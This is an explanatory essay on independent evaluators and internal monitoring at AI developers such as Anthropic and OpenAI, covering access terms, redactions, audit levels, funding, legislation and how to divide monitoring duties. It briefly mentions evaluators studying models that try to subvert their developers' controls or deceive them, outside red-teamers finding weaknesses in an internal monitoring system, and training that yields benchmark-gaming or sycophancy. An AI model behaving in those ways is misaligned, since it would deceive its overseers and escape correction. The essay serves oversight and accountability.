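Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Boero (2026) points out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

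Anthropic chose METR. Bank examiners, by contrast, answer to a regulator, and a bank cannot pick a different one.

METR had more influence over what it assessed. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three questions for developers: whether training hides signs of misaligned models, whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone noticing, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. On November 5, METR published an assessment of the third question at Anthropic.

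METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the report Anthropic published in August. The reviewers, who had seen extensive internal data, agree that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but they think it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. They were publicly questioning Anthropic's judgement about its own threshold.

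According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

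Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason when the subject is how to speed up AI research, and it concerns safety as well as profit. But even redactions with a narrow purpose can remove most of what a reader needs to check the conclusion.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that his company would also give evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations it had chosen, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

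| Evaluator | Length or scale | Subject | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six staff for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would detect it | OpenAI must confirm what employees say before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Two assessments, one only preliminarily agreed | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run and agreed access |
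| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture problems such as deception | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | What happens inside models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the detailed terms of its work with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

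The rule about internal models is a serious limit because a company's most capable models are often unreleased. Transluce will test at least one such model and must leave the results out of its public report. However, it will send the complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, which can halt a release. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

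Apollo Research negotiated a useful restriction that bars OpenAI from redacting material merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI may still remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the pilot.

The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is awkward for a company to assess a possible buyer impartially.

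The pilots for Apollo and Transluce end on a schedule, so OpenAI can drop an evaluator it dislikes by not agreeing to the next round. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce is negotiating for broader access with the company it is assessing.

Critics said the pilots fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz says the same of the programme as a whole,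 though he praises the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI started the programme voluntarily.

### Speaking to evaluators

Talking to staff matters because evaluators can't request documents they don't know exist. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees the evaluators can speak to. The evaluators can ask to speak to others, but if anyone not on the list approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

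A dispute at OpenAI in October had already made conversations with outside evaluators sensitive. On October 9 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the researcher had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

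Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policies to decide. In a Fortune opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats the firings as proof that self-policing is dangerous, but Koch works with AI whistleblowers and takes their side.

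Whoever is right, an employee who has read that a colleague lost a job after contact with METR will probably hesitate before volunteering a doubt about a safety test. An approved list gives the people on it explicit permission to talk, but it also lets the company decide whose doubts an evaluator is likely to hear first. Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told Apollo, so readers can at least learn that a gap exists.

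### How much confidence an audit can give

"Evaluation" can mean anything from a few days with a public chatbot to months inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Miles Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish audits along this range. The levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the system is, so a highly reliable audit could find that a system is dangerous.

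At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At the second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors use more non-public information, trust the company's statements less and look more broadly at the organisation. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet.

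METR's access to Anthropic has some features of the second level, but its November work covered only one kind of risk, not the whole company. Transluce's six-week pilot is even narrower.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to define metrics and criteria, not only validate the company's choices. An auditor who only recounted the hypothetical chatbot's harmful replies would correctly confirm its low rate per reply. This would not address the conflict of interest, because the product team would still have chosen the metric. An auditor who could choose the metric might instead report the much higher rate for long conversations.

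METR comes closest to this in its OpenAI pilot, since it decides what to look for within the training run. Transluce mainly examines tests that OpenAI designed, but it can judge whether they are any good and can run some of its own.

OpenAI says the first assessments in its four pilots concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the pilots is mainly about everyday harm to users. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also cover what they call emergent social phenomena, such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm. Outside evaluators are examining whether a model might deceive its developer, but OpenAI still decides by itself how to count users who depend emotionally on ChatGPT.

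Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the proposal, and they would have more work if companies needed audits. Staff of an AI insurance business also contributed, and that business would benefit from the paper's support for insurance. The paper discloses these affiliations.

### METR's independence and capacity

METR relies mainly on donations and says it has taken no funding from AI companies. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. In August 2026, it reported in its *Updates* that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

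METR also uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company could withdraw these tokens along with METR's access. Anthropic's criteria say evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, and METR meets the financial condition better than the operational one.

METR also has some interest in the success of the system it is judging. It prototyped the kind of safety framework that AI companies later adopted, so a finding that such frameworks don't work would reflect badly on its earlier advice. Its donors and staff worry about losing control of AI, which could instead bias it towards seeing danger in ambiguous evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, which is some evidence against a strong bias of this second kind.

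METR is also small. Its website lists about 25 technical staff, excluding its leaders, so six people at one company would be about a quarter of them. Companies compete with evaluators for the same specialists, and an evaluator who hopes to work at a lab later has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction, and OpenAI's protocols for its pilots include them.

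Companies sometimes have good reason to be cautious about giving outside evaluators access. METR, one such evaluator, disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

### Whether there is anything to audit yet

Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, thinks talk of auditing is premature. In her personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. No company's public claims cover all the important questions, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark.

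An auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedure without learning whether the procedure works. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce evidence first, by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them, and to publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy methods that work, scientists outside the industry could join the debate over standards, and readers could tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one.

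METR's November assessment of Anthropic fell well short of full openness, since readers got the conclusions without most of the best evidence. Cotra accepts that redactions make perfect openness impossible. But if companies routinely redact the most informative evidence, the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement because METR doesn't gain from a launch, although there is still nobody who can check METR's assessment.

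Her argument is strongest for risks that nobody has yet learned to measure. Outsiders can already check the answers to other questions. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. An outsider can check whether an attack got past a monitor, much as a second reading at a Gujarat factory could be checked against the auditor's. Outsiders can also check many everyday metrics, such as how often a classifier misses a conversation about suicide.

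### Who could pay instead

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, because free work does not scale easily and favours organisations with generous donors. But an evaluator paid by the company it evaluates has the same conflict of interest as an accountant paid by the client.

Pooled funding is the smallest change from what METR does now. Companies, foundations or governments could pay into a common fund, which would choose the evaluator, as the central pool in the Gujarat experiment did. No single company could punish a critical report by cutting the fee, but a company could still refuse to provide models or documents, so the pool would also need rules on access.

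Governments could also license private verification organisations. An evaluator could then lose its licence if it approved bad work. But if developers can choose among licensed firms, they can shop for a lenient one, as bond issuers did with rating agencies. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects US accounting firms. They also want standard contracts so that companies cannot shop for better terms.

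Liability insurers have a financial reason to check a developer's metrics. Suppose an insurer covers up to $1 billion of harm, and the true chance of paying the full amount is 2% a year. It needs a premium of $20 million just to cover its expected losses. If it accepts the developer's own estimate of 0.5% and charges $5 million, it loses $15 million a year on average. This incentive works best for frequent, moderate harms. In a $100 billion disaster, the insurer would pay only 1% of the damage and would have little reason to measure the rest. Some insurers have also asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks altogether.

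An industry standards body could set a common definition of the denominator so that companies don't each choose their own. Transluce already plans to report its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. But if developers funded the standards body, it might choose definitions that suit them all, and no rival would have a reason to object.

Government evaluators don't need to be paid by the company and can have a legal right to enter it. But they may lack expertise or the will to use their powers, as when JPMorgan's main supervisor did not follow up on reports that the bank had breached its risk limits. Political leaders can also change what evaluators look for or close their office.

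### Audit law in Illinois and Congress

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require no such audits. A yearly audit would make it harder for a developer to drop evaluators after a bad report, but it would do less about metric capture if auditors only check that the developer kept to thresholds it wrote itself.

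By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

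Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

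## Dividing the duties of AI monitoring

A chatbot needs monitoring every day, but outside evaluators work with a company for weeks or months. The company's own employees therefore have to do most of this work, and how credible the monitoring is depends on which employees do which part.

In trials, banks and audits, problems usually began when people who wanted a particular result could also choose how to measure it. Those people often knew the subject best, so excluding them would be a mistake. A reasonable compromise is to let the product team supply information and arguments at every step, and to give the final say to someone who doesn't gain from favorable results. The table applies this to nine duties. The "monitoring group" is a team of employees who neither build nor sell the product, and whose head reports to a board committee.

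| Duty | Who should hold it | What the product team may do |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a metric | Product team, and anyone else in the company | Propose freely |
| Approve it | Monitoring group | Argue its case in writing |
| Set the threshold | Board decides how much harm to tolerate; monitoring group turns that into a number | Estimate the cost of false alarms |
| Hold the raw logs | Security staff outside the product team | Read, but not edit or delete |
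| Run the measurement | Monitoring group | Help build the software |
| Label doubtful cases | Outside specialists | Explain how the product works |
| Decide the consequence | Board, in advance | Ask for an exception |
| Change the metric | Monitoring group, with notice to an outside auditor | Request a change |
| Publish | Monitoring group, on fixed dates | Correct errors of fact |

### Reasons for the allocation

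The product team should propose metrics because it knows where the product tends to break. Other teams should also be able to propose them, because otherwise the product team can leave a harm unmeasured by not proposing a metric for it. Under this division, OpenAI's Model Behavior team could have proposed a metric for the behaviour that made it uneasy about GPT-4o.

The monitoring group approves metrics, so it needs the expertise and standing to provide what bank regulators call "effective challenge." If it withholds approval, the old metric stays in force, so the product team gains nothing by hurrying the group.

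A threshold determines how harm is divided among people, and expertise alone can't settle what that division should be. The board should decide how many harmful replies the company will tolerate and how many false alarms it will accept to prevent one harmful reply. The monitoring group can then work out the score and rate that match those decisions. Directors aren't neutral, since they also want the company to grow, but outsiders can object to a ratio that the board publishes. If Meta had published the ratio behind its 95% bar for banning advertisers, people who had lost money to scammers could have disputed it.

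Every later check depends on the raw logs. The security staff can make tampering detectable by sending an outside auditor a daily digital fingerprint of the logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The auditor can hold this code without seeing any conversations. The company can still delete old conversations to protect privacy if it does so on a fixed schedule.

The monitoring group should also run the measurement on a fixed schedule, because a team that chooses when to measure can repeat the measurement after a bad week until the result improves. Outside specialists should label doubtful cases without knowing which version of the model produced them. Even experts often disagree about such labels, so a slight bias towards the company would be hard to notice. The monitoring group should hire the specialists, since advisers can come to favour the side they work for,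 even when they are paid a flat fee.

The board should decide what happens when a metric crosses a threshold, such as a launch delay, before anybody sees the result. The delay then happens by default, and an executive who wants to go ahead has to ask for a written exception. When the monitoring group publishes its results, lawyers may remove personal data, but nobody may hold back a report because it is unwelcome.

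### The invented chatbot under this division

The chatbot from the first section has 10 million conversations a day, of which 2,900 contain a harmful reply. The company has promised to delay its next version if the rate exceeds 0.02%.

The product team proposes a single rate over all conversations, and the monitoring group finds a weakness in it. If marketing brings in 9 million more short conversations a day, with the usual 0.01% rate, harmful replies rise from 2,900 to 3,800. But the rate falls to

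3,800 ÷ 19,000,000 = 0.02%,

and the company no longer has to delay. The group therefore approves the metric only with two additions, the rate in long conversations and the total number of harmful replies, each with its own threshold.

Each week, the specialists label a random sample of 500 conversations instead of reading all 12,600 that the looser classifier flags each day. This takes about 42 hours at five minutes per conversation. They find that about 21% are harmful, which implies roughly 2,600 harmful conversations a day. An estimate from a sample of this size is usually within about 450 of the true figure. Even 2,150 a day would exceed the threshold of 2,000, so one person can show in a week that the company has crossed it.

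The product team then points out, correctly, that the classifier labels long conversations poorly, and asks to drop them until the labels improve. In the first section, the same request gave the product team control of the metric. With the duties divided, the monitoring group can publish the rate without long conversations, 0.01%, as an extra figure, but the threshold still applies to the rate that includes them, 0.029%. Specialists continue to label long conversations by hand, so the product team can't avoid the threshold by leaving the classifier as it is.

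The delay might still be a mistake. If the next version halves the harm in long conversations, holding it back exposes users to about 1,000 extra harmful replies a day. The executive can make that argument to the board. If the board agrees, the company publishes the exception and the reasons for it.

### Supporting rules

Before launch, the company should register each metric in a dated entry, as researchers do when they preregister a trial. The entry should include the metric's definition, sample, denominator and threshold, and the consequence of crossing that threshold. Full details of an abuse detector would help people evade it, so the company can file those with the outside auditor and publish the rest.

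After any change to a metric's definition, the company should report results under the old and new definitions side by side for a set period, such as six months. If it still has the logs, it should also apply the new one to the months before the change.

Some harms will have no metric. Staff, users and families need a way to report these to the monitoring group. The group should log each report, answer it by a deadline and tell the board how many remain open. It can begin an exploratory count of a reported harm within days and set a threshold later.

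The checkers' pay and promotion should not depend on launches, usage or the opinion of anyone whose product they check. A bonus for each problem they find would bias them toward reporting too many. In Gujarat the researchers paid auditors for accuracy, and a company can do the same if someone remeasures a sample of the checkers' results.

Random backchecks can expose false reports and deter them. An outsider should choose which reports to check only after the monitoring group has submitted them. If each report has a 20% chance of being checked, as in Gujarat, and a check always exposes a false report, ten false reports have about an 11% chance of all escaping. If a check exposes a false report only half the time, that chance rises to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. When reports are frequent, a lower rate of checks can still deter false ones. With weekly reports and checks that always expose false ones, a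 5% chance of a check leaves only a 7% chance that a full year of false reports escapes. But a single false report has an 80% chance of escaping a 20% check, so the outsider should always check the report before a major launch.

### The three lines model and internal audit

The monitoring group produces the company's numbers, so someone else has to verify them. Many listed companies, especially in finance, use the three lines model to divide such work. The first line is the managers who run the business and are responsible for its risks. The second line is the risk, legal and compliance staff, who support and challenge those managers. The third line is internal audit, a team independent of senior management that tells the board whether everyone else is controlling risk properly. In an AI company, the product team would be in the first line and the monitoring group in the second. A large company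 would also need internal auditors.

Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that leading AI developers should have an internal audit team. Most directors work part-time and depend on information from executives, who may tell the directors what they want to hear. A chief auditor who reports separately to the board can tell it how far to trust the executives' reports, for example by pointing out that the method behind a risk estimate is flawed. Internal auditors could also examine how a company decides which tests to run, challenge biased readings of the results, and receive complaints from whistleblowers. Schuett found no public evidence that any leading developer had an internal audit team at the time, but noted that some might have had one without disclosing it.

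Internal auditors would slow some launches. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors might have found flaws that would have delayed the release by more weeks or months. Senior managers also find informal ways to influence auditors. Few people know both AI and auditing.

There is little evidence that the three lines model works. In an earlier paper, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Schuett found no good study of whether the whole model reduces risk. There is some encouraging evidence for internal audit on its own, though it rests on managers' perceptions rather than a count of harms. In a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, researchers found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units in the same company.

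A company also has to decide whether its internal auditors should be employees. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares the options. Employees know the systems and can review confidential information without it leaving the company, but their approval may look like the company approving its own work. An outside firm looks more independent, though it may also be selling consultancy to the company it audits. Gomez and colleagues prefer to have an employee as chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. They also recommend a cooling-off period before employees audit controls they recently helped design.

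Their paper warns about audits that only examine procedures. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies but failed to fix known weaknesses in its software, which attackers exploited in 2017. An internal auditor who reads the chatbot company's monitoring policy should therefore also recompute some of its figures from the logs.

### Separating engagement teams from evaluation

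The division so far leaves training largely to the people who build the product. Lange (2026) would go further, arguing in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that a company whose assistant people rely on for months owes them duties like a trustee's. One is a duty of loyalty, which bars the company from letting its interest in engagement shape the product at users' expense.

Lange therefore proposes separating the teams responsible for engagement and retention from those in charge of training, evaluation procedures and intervention thresholds (the levels at which the company steps in to protect a user). Independent reviewers would check whether training and evaluation serve users' interests, and the company would record the reasons for its decisions.

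The GPT-4o episode shows why training belongs on the list. Even an impartial monitoring group would have received a model already trained to please users. Lange sees this as the hardest part of the problem. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but in a commercial assistant the engagement metric is closely tied to what training optimises. Lange applies a rule from the law of trusts and similar relationships that requires eliminating a conflict of interest if possible, neutralising it if not, and stopping the activity if neither is possible. Separating the teams only neutralises the conflict, because the company still wants engagement.

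Legal scholars dispute whether digital companies can owe users such duties. The practical case for separate teams doesn't depend on that dispute, but it has limits. Employees on both teams may hold shares in the same company and answer to the same chief executive. Separating the teams also wouldn't stop raters from rewarding agreement, which, as Lange acknowledges, leads training on human ratings to produce sycophancy whatever the company's business model.

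A team can avoid bad results without changing any metric by claiming that measuring a harm would cost too much. Lange also proposes, therefore, that reviewers with no commercial tie to the company examine its cost estimates and be free to publish what they find. If the invented product team said it could not afford to label long conversations, a reviewer could reply that labelling 500 flagged conversations takes 42 hours. Closer monitoring also gives a company more power over its users, as Lange notes, so reviewers should see conversations without names wherever possible.

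### Boeing's delegated certification

Boeing had a formal separation of duties when it developed the 737 MAX, but this did not prevent two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, who are supposed to represent the regulator while they do it. Boeing paid the employees who did this work on the 737 MAX and managed their careers.

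*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes an internal Boeing survey of more than 520 members of the certification unit, conducted in November 2016 at the height of the certification work. Of the representatives who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those reported more than one such situation. Employees named heavy workloads, the schedule and their "dual role" among the causes. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report pressure, but employees who know the procedure may still be afraid to use it.

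The report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, is severe on both Boeing and the FAA. The survey recorded perceptions and does not show that pressure on these employees caused the crashes. It is more telling that, according to the report, some representatives raised important problems inside Boeing but did not keep the FAA adequately informed. As a result, the regulator often did not hear concerns that were known to the company, which had a deadline to meet.

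In February 2019, between the two 737 MAX crashes, Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, wrote to all of the company's directors about exhausted workers and poor quality. He told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the board never replied. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash, but the board could not have known that when it received his letter. A reporting channel therefore needs a log and a deadline for answers.

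Boeing later reorganised the certification unit. A panel required by Congress examined the changes through more than 250 interviews, and its report appeared in 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. The panel found fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation, but some remained, particularly through salaries and the rankings Boeing used for furloughs. Some engineers had new supervisors only "on paper" and still reported to the old ones. Company supervisors with authority over engineers' pay also took part in the annual audits of those engineers' certification work. Managers could end up investigating complaints from their own reporting chain.

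Boeing gave the panel no figures on whether its reforms were working. Product safety made up only about 4% of its executives' annual bonuses in 2022. An AI company could repeat all of these mistakes even if its monitoring group looks independent on an organisation chart. The company should therefore survey the group about pressure every year and send the answers directly to the board and the outside auditor.

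The rules on pay, reporting and backchecks would have addressed several of Boeing's weaknesses, but even with them, internal checks are unlikely to work if the regulator sides with the company. According to the FAA panel, FAA staff described cases in which their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled the certifying employees and the FAA's oversight team without consulting them.

### Objections to separation

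Checkers who work separately from a product team may lose touch with the product. The Boeing panel heard that some employees hesitated to discuss compliance with certifying engineers, partly because a heated discussion could look like interference. It also heard that experienced staff were leaving and that Boeing was not replacing them. An AI company can reduce this problem by dividing decisions between product engineers and checkers while encouraging them to talk freely and record what they agree. Engineers could also spend two years in the monitoring group, without checking their own earlier work. Some expertise would still be lost, and the company would have to pay well to attract people to a job less glamorous than building the next model.

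Speed is a more serious difficulty. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of about 110 days between major model releases, while internal auditors commonly review even high-risk areas only once a year. A quick review of an unexpected problem takes six to eight weeks, about half the time between releases. Yearly audits can work for governance arrangements, which change slowly, but not for tests of the models.

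Most everyday monitoring would not add to the delay, because software can compute a registered metric overnight. Changes take longer because someone has to review them. If a faulty classifier locks thousands of innocent users out of their accounts, the product team should be able to loosen the threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 48 hours unless the monitoring group approved it.

Critics of the three lines model also worry that it dilutes responsibility. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* quotes their complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A product manager might assume that the monitoring group will catch any problem, while the group assumes that the internal auditors will. The company should therefore name one person for each duty, keeping the product executive responsible for any harm the product causes and the head of the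 monitoring group responsible only for the accuracy of the numbers.

Critics add that the monitoring group may not realise it sees only what the business chooses to show it. This is a good reason to give the group the raw logs instead of a summary from the product team.

### A cheaper version for a small company

A 12-person firm that sells schools a tutoring chatbot running on another company's model can't afford the monitoring group that a large AI developer can. It can still divide the work so that no one person controls every step of monitoring.

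The employee in charge of the product proposes the metrics, and a colleague whose pay doesn't depend on sales approves them. Before launch, the two email the definitions and thresholds to an outside adviser, so that nobody at the firm can alter the record of when they were set. The firm sends its logs to storage that prevents early deletion. Once a month, a teacher from outside the firm labels 50 randomly chosen conversations, which takes about four hours and costs around $200 at $50 an hour.

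If the teacher finds nothing harmful in a sample of 50 conversations, the true rate of harmful conversations could still be almost 6%. After a year with no harmful case in 600 sampled conversations, the firm could be fairly confident that the average rate was below 0.5%, provided the teacher would have recognised any harm. To catch a serious but rare danger, such as a bad answer to a suicidal pupil, the firm would need more targeted checks. The teacher should also read every conversation a pupil or parent complains about, and the firm should run scripted tests before each update.

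Kim and colleagues have put their interview questions, best-practice rubric and report template online, and qualified staff inside a company can use them too, so the firm doesn't have to invent its own procedures. The firm can also hire auditors by the day and bring the work in-house as it grows. According to Gomez and colleagues, the British bank Monzo outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

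Outsiders have less reason to trust this version, because the owner can overrule everyone in the firm. Someone outside the firm should therefore recompute one randomly chosen monthly figure each quarter. Two small firms could do this for each other at almost no cost, but each would have a reason to go easy on the other. A school that buys the tutor would be a better choice, because its own pupils are harmed if the figure is wrong.
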